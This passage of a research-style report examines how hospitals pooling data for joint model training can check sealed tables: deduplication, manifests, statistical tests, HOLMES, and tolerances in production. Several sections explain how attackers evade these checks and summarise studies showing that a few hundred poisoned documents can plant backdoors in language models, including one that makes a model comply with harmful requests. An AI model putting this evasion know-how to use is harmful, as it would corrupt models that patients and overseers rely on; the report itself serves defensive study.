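The three protocols were also built to find exact copies. Abadi and colleagues suggest extending theirs with fuzzy hashing, which gives similar records the same hash. Wang and colleagues say that existing near-duplicate methods could replace the exact matching in their protocol. The hospitals would then have to decide how similar two records must be to count as duplicates, and a loose threshold deletes legitimate records.

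*Zyda* describes a dataset that began with 2 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. Deduplication at a similarity threshold of 0.8 left 1.5 trillion tokens, and a threshold of 0.4 left 1.3 trillion. Most of the matches at 0.8 looked very similar, but at 0.4 the developers noticed a different kind of match, including duplicates across formats.

A loose threshold could match different patients' discharge letters because hospitals write them from templates. Suppose two patients' letters have 1,000 pieces each, of which 600 come from the hospital's standard wording and the rest differ. Together the letters have 1,400 different pieces, so s is 600/1,400, or 0.43. At a threshold of 0.4, the check would treat them as duplicates and delete one patient's letter. Zyda's developers also group documents that are connected by a chain of matches, so two letters can be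 in the same group because each resembles a third. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* says that keeping near-duplicates can help if they are of high value.

The hospitals' table has the same problem. If the program ignored weight to catch copies with altered weights, about 3,100 pairs of genuine patient records would match by chance in a table of 5,000.

Even a loose threshold won't catch a paraphrase. MinHash measures whether two texts share strings of characters, and *Finding Similar Items* stresses that this differs from similarity of meaning. "The patient was admitted with chest pain" and "She came to hospital because her chest hurt" share no nine-character string, so their similarity is zero. Someone can therefore pad a collection by rewording each copied text, and the check won't find any duplicates.

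An attacker can likewise make every bad record different, and a small number of distinct poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a language model. In the hospitals' table, the 100 invented patients could have different ages and blood markers and weigh anything from 240 to 250 kg. They would distort the model almost as much as identical patients would, but few of their rows would match. Hospital C could also invent its 1,800 missing patients by drawing each age, weight, blood marker and label separately from its real rows. Its table would then contain about as many repeats as a table of real patients.

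## What does a comparison with declared statistics show?

A comparison with declared statistics shows whether a table matches the description its contributor gave in the manifest. It catches Hospital C's weights in pounds, most of which pass a range check, and an export that stops halfway. It doesn't catch the 1,800 patients that Hospital C invented by drawing values from its real rows, if the hospital counted them when it wrote the manifest.

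### What a manifest declares

Guidance on federated learning from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, lists what a manifest should contain. The manifest describes a dataset to the coordinator without revealing any records. It gives the number of rows, a summary of missing entries, the period the data cover, the definition of the label, the schema version, the split between training and test data, and any processing before training. The participant then signs or approves the manifest.

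GovTech's list has no means or histograms, although the guidance separately advises participants to compare summary statistics for important columns, how common the outcome is, and which units each participant uses. The hospitals could simply add these to the manifest. Hospital C's might look like this:

| Item | Hospital C's entry | Can a program recompute it from the table? |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,000 | Yes |
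| Missing weights | 105 | Yes |
| Mean weight | 75.00 kg | Yes |
| Weight histogram | Number of patients in each 10 kg band | Yes |
| Share of patients with label 1 | 20% | Yes |
| Period | Admissions in 2023 | No, the table has no dates |
| Label definition | Diagnosis within two years of admission | No |

The last two entries matter as much as the others, but the hospitals can't check them and have to trust each other. If Hospital C counted diagnoses within five years instead of two, every label would still be 0 or 1. Its share of sick patients would probably be higher than at the other hospitals, but a higher share could have many causes.

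A histogram can also identify a patient who is alone in the band above 200 kg, so the hospitals should merge bands that contain only a few patients.

### The file and the population

When Hospital C declares that "the mean weight is 75 kg", it may be claiming that the weights in this file average 75 kg. Or it may be claiming that the file is a fair sample of some population, such as all adults admitted to hospitals in the region, whose mean weight is 75 kg. A program can settle the claim about the file by computing the mean, but the claim about the population needs a statistical test, because even a fair sample differs a little from the population.

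To check the claim about the file, the program counts the rows, adds up the weights and counts the patients in each band. Counts have to match exactly, and a mean has to match to the declared number of decimal places. Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues (2023), in *HOLMES*, a system for testing data before joint training, do this without decimals. They store a mean of 75.12 as 7512, and a table of n patients passes if

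n × 7512 ≤ 100 × (sum of all weights) < n × 7513

Hospital C declared a mean of 75 kg, but the program computes 165, so the table fails by a wide margin. The ratio is 2.2, the number of pounds in a kilogram, so Hospital C's staff can probably guess what went wrong if the enclave sends them the recomputed mean. If only one ward used pounds, for 250 of 5,000 patients, the mean would rise to 79.5 kg and the table would still fail.

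Real clinical tables contain unit errors. *Automatic detection and resolution of measurement-unit conflicts in aggregated data* describes the records of 536 heart patients from a hospital in Nebraska, in which the units changed from row to row and nobody had recorded them. One patient's height was recorded as 1.82 and the next one's as 179. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* reports that only 73.1 per cent of about 6.3 billion laboratory records in a cancer database had the correct unit before the researchers' software corrected them. About 7 per cent had no unit.

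The distribution of values in a column can show which unit they are in. In *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD*, researchers combined kidney patients' records from several sources, which used up to six units for creatinine, a blood marker. Where the unit was unknown, they chose the one whose expected distribution was closest to that of the recorded values.

Whether the check catches an honest mistake depends on where the declared number came from. Suppose Hospital C's staff get the mean from the hospital's database, and the weights change to pounds only during the export. The manifest and the table then disagree, and the check catches the error. But if the staff calculate the mean from the exported file, the manifest and the table will both give 165 kg, and the check will miss the error. Staff at the other hospitals may still catch it, because they can read the manifest,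 but not the table, and they know that patients don't weigh 165 kg on average.

### Three statistical tests

Suppose the other hospitals want to know whether Hospital C's patients could come from the same population as Hospital A's. The simplest test compares the means. If x̄ is a hospital's mean weight, s its standard deviation and n its number of patients, the program computes

t = |x̄₁ − x̄₂| / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

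The denominator is roughly how far apart the two means would typically be by chance. For large tables, the usual limit for t is 1.96, because t exceeds that only 5 per cent of the time when both samples are fair and come from the same population. With 5,000 patients at each hospital, Hospital C's values in pounds give a t of about 175.

The test is almost too sensitive for tables of this size. If both hospitals have a standard deviation of 15 kg, the denominator is 0.3 kg, so they fail the test when their means differ by more than about 0.6 kg. Two honest hospitals could easily differ by that much because one has older patients, so they also have to decide how large a difference they will tolerate.

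Categories, such as age groups or outcome labels, need a different test. Pearson's chi-squared test compares the number of patients observed in each category, O, with the number expected, E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Suppose that, according to the regional figures, a sample of 1,000 patients should contain 200 under 40, 300 aged 40 to 59, 350 aged 60 to 79, and 150 aged 80 or over. Hospital C's sample has 180, 290, 370 and 160. The four terms are 2.0, 0.3, 1.1 and 0.7, so χ² is 4.1. The 5 per cent limit for four categories is 7.8, so the sample passes. If the sample had matched the expected counts except that an error moved 50 patients from the 40-to-59 group to the under-40 group, χ² would be 20.8 and the sample would fail.

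The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance compares whole distributions of numbers. For any weight x, let F(x) be the share of patients who weigh x or less. The distance is the largest gap between two hospitals' shares at any weight:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

JMP's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test*, a guide from a maker of statistics software, compares particle counts from two furnaces. The gap is largest at eight particles, where the cumulative shares are 0.9 and 0.2, so D is 0.7. For a column of weights in kilograms and the same column in pounds, D is about 0.94, with the largest gap at a value near 107. The limit for two hospitals with 5,000 patients each is about 0.03. If the program has only a histogram, it can measure the gap only at the band edges and may slightly underestimate D.

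D can reveal a change that does not affect the mean. Suppose someone at Hospital C replaces half the weights with 60 kg and the other half with 90 kg. The mean is still 75 kg and the standard deviation is still 15 kg, but half the patients now weigh 60 kg or less, compared with about 16 per cent before, so D is 0.34. But D is not very sensitive to a few extreme values. The 100 invented patients who each weighed 250 kg change it by at most 0.01.

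No single statistic catches every problem, which is a reason to declare several. The table shows what each would detect if Hospital C had declared 5,000 patients, a mean weight of 75 kg and an illness rate of 20 per cent.

| What happened to the table | Patients | Mean weight | D for weight | Share with label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The export used pounds | 5,000 | 165 | 0.94 | 20% |
| The export stopped at row 3,000 | 3,000 | About 75 | Near 0 | About 20% |
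| Someone swapped the labels 0 and 1 | 5,000 | 75 | 0 | 80% |
| Someone replaced all weights with 60 or 90 | 5,000 | 75 | 0.34 | 20% |
| Someone sorted the labels separately | 5,000 | 75 | 0 | 20% |

Comparing the declared share of sick patients with the share in the data reveals the swapped labels, which a schema check misses. The sorted labels pass every comparison here because each statistic describes only one column.

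### A contributor that corrupts first and declares afterwards

The comparison assumes that the manifest is right. Suppose Hospital C has 3,200 patients, invents another 1,800, and then computes its statistics from the padded table. It declares 5,000 patients, the program counts 5,000, and the means and histograms match exactly. An attacker who swaps the weights of some sick and healthy patients before preparing the manifest would also pass.

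A match between a table and its manifest shows only that two documents from the same hospital agree. Committing to the manifest doesn't help, because the hospital corrupted the data before committing. Asking for more statistics or more decimal places doesn't help either, because the hospital can compute them all from the same corrupted file.

The manifest still has some value against a dishonest hospital, because it is a signed statement that the hospital had 5,000 patients in 2023, and an auditor who later visits can compare it with the hospital's files. Without the manifest, Hospital C could say it had never made a specific claim. But the deterrent depends on an auditor actually visiting.

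### Proof-of-Data

Some systems rely on declarations even though participants could profit from false ones. *Proof-of-Data* (Liu, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) proposes a federated learning network that has no central organiser, is open to anyone, and pays participants for the data they contribute. The network's data check is meant to protect honest participants from others who claim rewards for forged data.

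Each participant declares a bell curve, or Gaussian, for every column of its data, giving numbers such as the mean and the spread. The network splits the column's range into intervals and, for each one, compares the average of the participant's values with the average that the declared curve implies.

The network does this without seeing individual values. As in Prio, the participant splits each value into two random-looking shares. It sends one to a server and the other to a separate computer called a privacy peer, and only the combined totals reveal anything. To prevent it from changing its data once the checks begin, the participant must also arrange one set of shares in a square grid and send a hash of every row and column. For 10,000 values, that takes 200 hashes. When the network examines a value, the participant must supply everything in its row and column so the network can verify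 the hashes.

These precautions tie the participant to one set of data, but the participant can still forge that set by drawing random numbers from a bell curve and declaring the same curve. The forged data then match the declaration better than most real data would, since few real columns follow a bell curve exactly.

The comparison, as Liu and colleagues describe it, also seems weak. If weights have a mean of 75 kg and a standard deviation of 15 kg, patients in the interval from 80 to 90 kg average about 84.6 kg. If the mean is 95 kg instead, they average about 85.4 kg. A 20 kg error in the declared mean thus changes the interval's average by less than a kilogram, because any patient between 80 and 90 kg weighs roughly 85 kg. Counting the patients in each interval, as a histogram does, would detect the error easily.

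Liu and colleagues tested the network with 4,000 simulated participants on a large collection of photographs. When participants had similar amounts of data and behaved honestly, the model was 92.02 per cent accurate, compared with 92.03 per cent for ordinary federated learning. They also measured how fairly the network divided rewards, but not how often it caught forged data, which is what the check is for. They acknowledge that the network can't resist what they call a data redundancy attack. Judging by the name, participants in such an attack collect rewards for repeated data, and the rewards depend partly on each participant's number of records.

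### Registries, censuses and earlier audits

To avoid this circularity, the hospitals need a number that Hospital C didn't supply, which a disease registry might have. Suppose the regional registry lists 640 new cases at Hospital C for the relevant years, while the hospital's manifest implies 1,000, a fifth of its 5,000 patients. The hospital then has to explain the difference. People can make this comparison outside the enclave because it doesn't require the sealed table. The program in the enclave then confirms that the sealed table has the statistics in the manifest. An exact match proves little alone, but combined with an outside number, it lets people who can't see the data check claims about them.

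For the comparison to be valid, the registry must define the disease as the hospitals do, cover the same period and be reasonably complete. It must also get its information independently of the data being checked. If Hospital C's database automatically reports cases to the registry, an error in the database will appear in both places. A registry of sick patients also can't show whether Hospital C invented healthy ones.

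Hospital patients are older and sicker than the general public, so an honest hospital's patient ages would fail a strict comparison with national census ages. Statistics on hospital admissions would be a better reference, though even these may not suit a hospital that specialises in children or obesity. GovTech expects participants to differ in their populations, outcomes and recording practices, and mostly suggests documenting the differences or adjusting for them.

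An earlier audit avoids this problem because it concerns the same hospital. If auditors found a mean weight of 75 kg in last year's files, a mean of 165 kg this year must be a mistake. A mean of 78 kg is harder to judge, since the hospital may have opened a new clinic. The audit also supports only the figures the auditors looked at, and it is weaker evidence than an auditor's certificate for this year's table.

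If there is no suitable outside source, the program can compare the four hospitals with each other. This assumes that their patients are similar and that most of the tables are right. If three hospitals exported patients' weights in pounds, the program would flag the one that used kilograms.

A contributor that knows the reference figures can pass all these comparisons more easily, and census figures are public. Hospital C could draw its invented patients' ages from the published distribution and produce a table that fits that distribution better than an honest table would. An outside number still restricts what a dishonest hospital can submit, because the hospital can no longer declare whatever its table contains.

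### HOLMES

HOLMES lets organisations test each other's data against outside figures without an enclave. It protects each organisation from all the others, even if they collude and break the rules.

HOLMES is an addition to secure multiparty computation, in which the contributors hold random-looking shares of each other's data and train a model on the shares. Running statistical tests on the shares would be very slow, because every multiplication requires the contributors to exchange messages. Chang and colleagues noticed that most of the work concerns one contributor's data at a time, so each contributor can compute its own mean or histogram and give the others a zero-knowledge proof that the result is right. Such a proof shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else. Only the last few calculations, such as the formula for t, use multiparty computation.

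Contributors load their data before anyone reveals which tests will run, so they can't adjust the data to pass those tests. A contributor that pretends to lose its connection after seeing the tests has to use the same data when the process restarts. But a contributor can still corrupt its data before loading it, and can probably guess that the others will check age and weight.

The contributors must also ensure that the proofs and the training use the same data. The problem is the same as with a checking program and a training program that read different files. Here, the contributors jointly pick a random number β after loading, and compute

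ρ = r + x₁β + x₂β² + … + xₙβⁿ

from both copies of the data, where the x's are the values in the table and r is a random number that hides their sum. If the copies differ anywhere, the results can agree for at most n of the roughly 4.6 × 10¹⁸ possible values of β. This took less than a hundredth of a second in the main experiment.

That experiment used a bank's telephone marketing records to simulate two banks, with 41,188 records each, that wanted to train a model together. The banks tested whether their customers' ages resembled those in the national census, whether their calls had similar lengths, and whether their customers came from a balanced range of backgrounds.

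| Step | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Loading the data into the proof system | 0.27 |
| Range checks on all 21 columns | 5.40 |
| Histogram of ages and chi-squared test | 0.76 |
| Mean, variance and t-test for call length | 0.12 |
| Chi-squared test on age, job, marital status and education together | 22.3 |
| Whole run | 29.19 |

With two to ten banks, doing everything by ordinary secure multiparty computation took 77 to 264 times as long as using HOLMES. HOLMES is still slow compared with an enclave, but it doesn't require trusting a chip manufacturer.

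Testing four columns together took most of the time. Age group, job, marital status and education have 37,500 possible combinations, and counting them directly while hiding each customer's combination takes about 100,000 seconds, more than a day. HOLMES instead assigns each combination a list of 200 pseudorandom values, each +1 or −1, and adds up the lists for all customers. The distance between this total and the one expected from the reference figures approximates the distance between the full histograms. Chang and colleagues point out in their conference slides that this works only if the reference figures are public.

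Chang and colleagues also measured how much corruption it takes for data to fail a test. They generated 40,000 numbers with a mean of 17 and a standard deviation of 10, and gave half to a simulated attacker, who changed randomly chosen values by 1. The data failed the chi-squared tests once the attacker had changed about 5 per cent of the values, the tests of means at about 10 per cent, and a test that compares variances at about 13 per cent.

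Those figures are probably optimistic. For the chi-squared tests, the reference distribution came from the dataset itself, and a census would not match a bank's customers so closely. For the means, changing a tenth of the values by 1 shifts the average by only 0.1, which is about as much as two random halves of the data differ by chance, so the result depends on the random split. In the marketing data, the corruption sometimes made the means agree better at first, because the attacker's half had a lower mean to begin with.

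An attacker who plans the changes would do better than one who makes them at random. Chang and colleagues state in their slides that "distribution testing cannot detect input poisoning attacks", meaning attacks that make small changes to the inputs. They present the tests as an improvement on range checks. For example, requiring a mean age near 50 rules out a table in which everyone is 119, which a range check with a limit of 120 would accept.

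Each test also reveals whether the table passed, and repeated tests can reveal much more. Chang and colleagues describe an organisation that wants to know how effective another's drug is. It asks whether the mean effect is 0.01, then 0.02, and so on until a test passes. Chang and colleagues suggest allowing only an agreed list of tests or limiting how many anyone may request. The hospitals need a similar rule, even with an enclave. Otherwise, someone could propose one value after another until they learned a statistic that a hospital had left out of its manifest.

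### Testing the finished model

A customer or regulator with no access to the training data and no say in the training may want to know whether a certain share of the records described women. In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) try to answer this from the model itself, to protect the customer or regulator from a company that lies about its training data. The work precedes Laminator and has the same lead author.

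The customer needs its own data from the same population. It uses this data to train up to a thousand small models on samples with different proportions of women. It then trains a classifier to identify the proportion of women in a model's training data from the numbers in the model's first layer, and applies the classifier to the company's model. This requires the company to hand over the model but not the data.

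The accuracy of this method depends greatly on the proportion being checked. For models trained on census records, Duddu and colleagues set the classifier to wrongly accept 5 per cent of models. It then correctly accepted every model trained only on women or only on men, but just 13 per cent of those whose data were about half women. Regulators would probably ask about that proportion most often. The classifier did better on models trained on X-rays of hands, correctly accepting 53 per cent of those whose data were about half women.

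The company can also cheat by slightly altering the first layer and retraining the others to restore the model's accuracy. In a test on a network of scientific citations, the classifier accepted every altered model. When the researchers included altered models in the classifier's training, it accepted none. They conclude that this makes the method robust, but on the census data the improved classifier still accepted up to 35 per cent of altered models for some proportions.

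For doubtful cases, Duddu and colleagues use secure two-party computation. The company splits its data into shares for two servers, run by organisations that must not collude. The servers count the women and then train the model on the same shares, so the company can't substitute other data after the count. The count is exact for whatever data the company supplies, and the servers exchange only about 0.01 gigabytes to produce it. Training took 18 to 35 minutes, but the servers exchanged between 229 and 1,438 gigabytes.

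The customer can combine the methods in two ways. It can set the classifier to accept few bad models and let companies whose models are rejected appeal for a check on the servers. Or it can set the classifier to reject few good models and have the servers check a random selection of those it accepts. Either way, the servers check only some of the models.

Duddu and colleagues decided against enclaves because of side-channel attacks and because every company and customer would need one, though Laminator later did the counting in an enclave. Hospitals that already have an enclave gain little from testing the model, because the program can count the patients in each table directly and before training, while the finished model reflects all four hospitals' patients combined.

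## How much bad data fits inside tolerances that honest contributors can meet?

A comparison with outside figures, such as regional statistics or the other hospitals' tables, needs a tolerance because honest data never match such figures exactly. If the tolerance is too narrow, the program keeps rejecting honest tables. A tolerance wide enough for honest hospitals to pass can also let some bad records through, and in a large dataset there can be more of these than some attacks need.

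### False alarms add up

A false alarm occurs when a check rejects honest, usable data. The hospitals can choose how often a statistical test raises one. At the usual 5 per cent level, a fair sample fails one test in 20.

Suppose the hospitals add laboratory results until their table has 50 columns, and test every column at the 5 per cent level. If the columns are independent, an honest hospital's table has a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of raising at least one false alarm, and raises 2.5 on average. Even with only four columns, the four hospitals' tables need 16 tests between them, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 56 per cent.

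Real columns are rarely independent. Weight and blood pressure, for example, tend to rise together, so their false alarms tend to coincide. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore usually below 92 per cent, but the hospitals can't tell how far below without knowing how the columns are related.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5 per cent among the columns. If 50 columns are each tested at 0.1 per cent, an honest table fails at most 5 per cent of the time. This holds whether or not the columns are independent, because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the chances for the separate columns.

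This correction makes every test less sensitive. In the test that compares two means, the limit for t rises from 1.96 to 3.29. For two hospitals with 5,000 patients each and a standard deviation of 15 kg, the difference in mean weight needed to raise an alarm rises from 0.59 kg to 0.99 kg. Suppose the scales at Hospital C read 0.9 kg too heavy, and the two hospitals' patients are otherwise alike. The original test detects this 85 per cent of the time, and the corrected one only 39 per cent. A table in pounds, with a t of about 175, fails either way. The correction therefore has little effect on the detection of large mistakes, but it helps an attacker who makes small changes.

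The hospitals could instead count alarms and reject a table only if at least six of the 50 columns fail at the 5 per cent level. If the columns are independent, this rule rejects an honest table about 4 per cent of the time. It works well for faults that affect many columns slightly, such as an export that leaves out one ward. But it would miss a fault in a single column, so the hospitals would still need a separate test for large errors like the pounds.

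### Honest hospitals differ

All these percentages assume that honest hospitals' patients are random samples from the same population. Real hospitals treat different populations, and contributing more records reduces sampling error but not these differences.

Suppose patients in the region weigh 75 kg on average and Hospital C's weigh 77 kg, with the same standard deviation of 15 kg, and all the data are correct. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative shares, is about 0.053. For 10,000 patients and a known regional distribution, the 5 per cent limit is 0.0136, so Hospital C's distance is about four times the limit. The limit shrinks as the number of patients grows, so with a million patients the distance would be about 39 times the limit, although the difference is real and harmless.

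The hospitals would need a tolerance of about 0.07 for Hospital C to pass reliably. They could narrow it by comparing patients of the same age, if age explains why Hospital C's patients are heavier. But dividing 10,000 patients into five equal age groups makes the sampling limit in each group 2.2 times as wide and requires five times as many tests. Grouping also doesn't help with differences that no column explains, such as those caused by an obesity clinic.

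The spread among honest hospitals can also be estimated only very roughly, because four hospitals give only four mean weights. Even if the means follow a normal distribution, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. One of the four may also be the attacker, whose unusual data would then help widen the tolerance.

### Tolerances in production

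Companies that receive a new batch of data every day have much more information to work with, but they still struggle with false alarms. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's attempts to stop its models from retraining on faulty data. The datasets have tens of thousands of columns, and at least one is almost always broken, often without affecting the model's predictions.

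Engineers at Meta first received an alert whenever the share of filled entries in a column fell by more than 30 per cent. So many of these alerts were false that the engineers silenced them. Some got better results by adjusting the threshold by hand, but this took months, and the best threshold varied widely between datasets. The engineers eventually abandoned the method.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also raised many false alarms, more likely because of the amount of data than because of outliers. With a million records, even a test statistic of 0.01 is seven times the limit for significance at the 5 per cent level. Shankar and colleagues say that if 1 per cent of the records are outliers, the statistic may be large even though the model may hardly suffer. That can't be right for the standard version of the test, in which 1 per cent of the records can move the statistic by at most 0.01.

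Shankar and colleagues' own method, GATE, groups columns that tend to change together and looks for days when the groups behave unusually. It computes six statistics for each column, including the mean, the share of filled entries and the frequency of the most common value, and compares them with the previous week's. They tested it on two Instagram datasets, each covering about a month, and counted a day's data as faulty if the models' performance then fell by more than a set amount. With thresholds set to catch 90 per cent of the faulty days, a GATE alarm was on average 2.1 times as likely to be right as one from an earlier method.

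Two months of data from one company are limited evidence. Much of GATE's advantage also comes from grouping columns, which matters little in a table with four columns, and Shankar and colleagues suggest simpler methods for datasets with few columns. GATE took at least a week to produce meaningful alarms because at first it had too few earlier days for comparison.

*Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023) learns the tolerances from earlier batches. The paper reports tests on 2,000 production pipelines at Microsoft, which in practice means 1,000 numeric columns and 1,000 categorical columns, each followed over 60 runs.

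For each column, the program computes a statistic, such as the share of filled entries, on every earlier batch. It then takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the results and accepts a new batch if its value lies within β of μ. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance,

chance of a false alarm ≤ (σ/β)²

In one of their examples, 90 per cent of entries were filled on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A tolerance of 5 points either way gives a false alarm at most 4 per cent of the time, and a tolerance of 10 points at most 1 per cent.

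Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent for any distribution requires a tolerance β of almost 32 standard deviations, compared with 3.3 if the statistic follows a bell curve. Tu and colleagues therefore use the bell curve for means and counts, and a slightly tighter inequality for distances.

The program combines several checks on each column and keeps the sum of their false-alarm limits below a target. This is like dividing 5 per cent among 50 columns, except that the shares don't have to be equal. To choose the checks, the program plants 60 variations of common faults in the data, such as missing entries and wrong units, and favours checks that catch many faults with little risk of false alarms. It usually chooses two or three checks per column.

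The method did better overall than more than 20 others in 60,000 tests on real batches and 40,000 on batches that the researchers had swapped for similar-looking columns. Google's and Amazon's tools, which use fixed thresholds, raised few false alarms but missed many faults. In earlier work on Auto-Validate, which infers text patterns, Song and He had found that Google's library raised too many false alarms, perhaps because their test relied on lists of permitted values. Settings that suit one column can be far too strict or too loose for another.

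The method works with as few as seven earlier batches, although 28 gave the best precision. It assumes these batches have no faults, which is reasonable at Microsoft because engineers usually check the first few runs of a new pipeline by hand. Tu and colleagues also inspected 100 of the columns and found no problems.

A sealed contribution usually comes with no history and gets no inspection. Hospital C hands over one table, once, and nobody else may look at it. The hospital could supply statistics from previous years, but it would then in effect choose its own tolerance, since statistics that varied widely would justify a wide tolerance. If the hospitals retrain their model every year, they will gradually build up a history inside the enclave. Treating the early tables as clean would still be unsafe, because an attacker might have been a member from the start.

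### From a tolerance to a number of records

Suppose an attacker replaces m of the n patients in a table. Replacing one patient changes the number who weigh x or less by at most one, so replacing m patients changes it by at most m. Dividing by n gives the largest possible change in the cumulative share F:

|F after − F before| ≤ m/n at every weight x

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the table and any reference distribution therefore also changes by at most m/n. For a large table and a known reference distribution, the 5 per cent limit for this distance is about 1.36/√n. Setting the two equal gives

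m = 1.36 × √n

The table below compares this number with the number of records that corresponds to a fixed tolerance of 0.07, which allows for honest differences between hospitals.

| Records in the table | 5% limit | Limit in records | Limit as a share | Tolerance of 0.07, in records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0136 | 136 | 1.36% | 700 |
| 100,000 | 0.0043 | 430 | 0.43% | 7,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00136 | 1,360 | 0.136% | 70,000 |

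When the table grows a hundredfold, the share of bad records that fits within the sampling limit falls to a tenth of its previous value, but the number of bad records that fits grows tenfold. The test therefore gets better at detecting a given percentage of bad data but worse at detecting a given number of bad records. With the fixed tolerance, the share stays the same, so the number grows in proportion to the table.

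The limits are even wider if the program compares two hospitals' tables of equal size, because both samples vary by chance. This raises the 136 records to 192. Testing 50 columns at 0.1 per cent each would instead raise the 136 to 195.

These numbers indicate a scale, not a sharp limit. Honest data already differ from the reference by chance, on average by about 0.87/√n, or the equivalent of 87 records in a table of 10,000. If an attacker replaces the 136 lightest patients with 136 at the top of the weight range, the table almost certainly fails. If the attacker replaces only 68, it fails about 40 per cent of the time. The limit does not restrict invented patients at all if their weights follow the reference distribution.

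The 100 invented patients who weigh 250 kg, in a table of 10,000, show how much the choice of statistic matters. They badly distort a fitted line. But if the other 9,900 patients are a fair sample of the region, the table passes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test about 62 per cent of the time at the 5 per cent level, and about 98 per cent of the time at the 0.1 per cent level.

A test of the mean is more likely to catch these patients, because they raise it by 1.75 kg and sampling error alone would justify a tolerance of less than half a kilogram. But if the hospitals allow 2.5 kg because honest hospitals differ, the table will usually pass that test too. The standard deviation rises from 15 to about 23 kg, which is harder to explain by differences between honest hospitals. Comparing the standard deviation as well is therefore worthwhile, and an attacker would then have to avoid such extreme weights.

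A wide tolerance can also let through triggers made of ordinary values, such as those of Pleiter and colleagues, which would take up to about 600 rows in the hospitals' pool. Suppose Hospital C picks 600 of its 5,000 patients at random and sets their weights to 75 kg, the regional average, as part of a trigger. About half of them had weighed less, so the share of patients below 75 kg falls by about 0.06. That drop is three times the sampling limit for 5,000 patients, but it would usually pass a tolerance of 0.07.

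Counting how often the most common value appears, as GATE does, would help detect this change. If the hospitals record weight in whole kilograms, about 3 per cent of patients in an honest table weigh exactly 75 kg, compared with 14 per cent in the altered table. But the hospitals would have to think of that check in advance, and an attacker who knew about it could choose patients who already weigh 75 kg or change fewer weights.

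### How many records does an attack need?

Whether this room for bad data matters depends on how many bad records an attack needs. A larger dataset gives the model some protection against an attack that needs a fixed share of the data, because the sampling limit shrinks as a share of the dataset. But it makes an attack that needs a fixed number of records easier to hide.

In the largest experiment on this question, Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and their training data ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions and trained each combination three times.

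Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

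With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size, and 500 documents also worked at every size. With 100, the attack failed. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models given the standard amount, but the extra text apparently did not protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

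The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean ones were about as long, the smallest dataset had about 3.6 million documents and the largest about 155 million. By the formula above, the 5 per cent limit for a single statistic, such as document length, comes to about 2,600 documents in the smallest dataset and 17,000 in the largest. The attack needed 250 in both. That number is below the limit of 1.36√n in any dataset with more than about 34,000 records.

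Comparing summary statistics is therefore a poor defence against this attack. Other filters might do better. One that measures how predictable each document is could probably find many of the poisoned documents, because random tokens look nothing like ordinary text. Souly and colleagues leave data filtering to future work.

They also ran smaller tests of two other behaviours by giving existing models further training. In one, the model switched from English to German after the trigger, and in the other it complied with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training set. To make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages more than 80 per cent of the time, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

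However, the number depended on how they trained the model. With 1,000 examples in total, changing the learning rate (how far each training step adjusts the model) moved the required number from 20 to 90. Later training on clean data also weakened the backdoors. When the researchers trained a poisoned model to answer German questions in English, 50 to 100 examples were enough to make the language switching much less frequent.

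Souly and colleagues describe the behaviours they tested as a "narrow subset of backdoors" and don't know whether more complex ones need more data. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share of the data, but none of their backdoors worked with fewer than 750. The attack in *Phantom Transfer* (2026), however, depended on the share of poisoned data.

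*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* applies the idea of a fixed count to medicine. It cites research in which backdooring an image classifier took about 200 to 400 poisoned images, whether the classifier trained on 10,000 images or a million. It concludes that one insider could submit enough poisoned records over several weeks or months, and that they would be "statistically invisible" among millions of records from dozens of institutions. The arithmetic above supports this for the statistics of a single column, because 400 records are well below the limit of 1,360 for a table of a million. But results for images and one kind of backdoor may well not hold for tables of patient records or for other kinds of backdoor.

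For tables, Pleiter and colleagues report their results as shares of the data, so it is unclear whether 600 rows would still be enough in a pool ten times the size. The hospitals could test this on their own model before anyone releases a key. Hospital A could plant a trigger in a copy of its own table, train the model on it, and repeat this with different numbers of poisoned rows and amounts of clean data. If 50 rows are enough at every size it tries, no tolerance that honest hospitals can meet will keep that trigger out.

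## Which kinds of corruption can none of these checks see?

The four checks miss any corruption that doesn't change what they measure. Narrowing the tolerance doesn't help, because the expected and observed values already match exactly. Such corruption can still ruin a model. In the worst cases, each column of a hospital's table is correct on its own, and only the relationships between columns are wrong.

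A check computes some statistics T from a dataset D, such as the number of patients and their mean weight, and derives its verdict from those statistics alone:

verdict = f(T(D))

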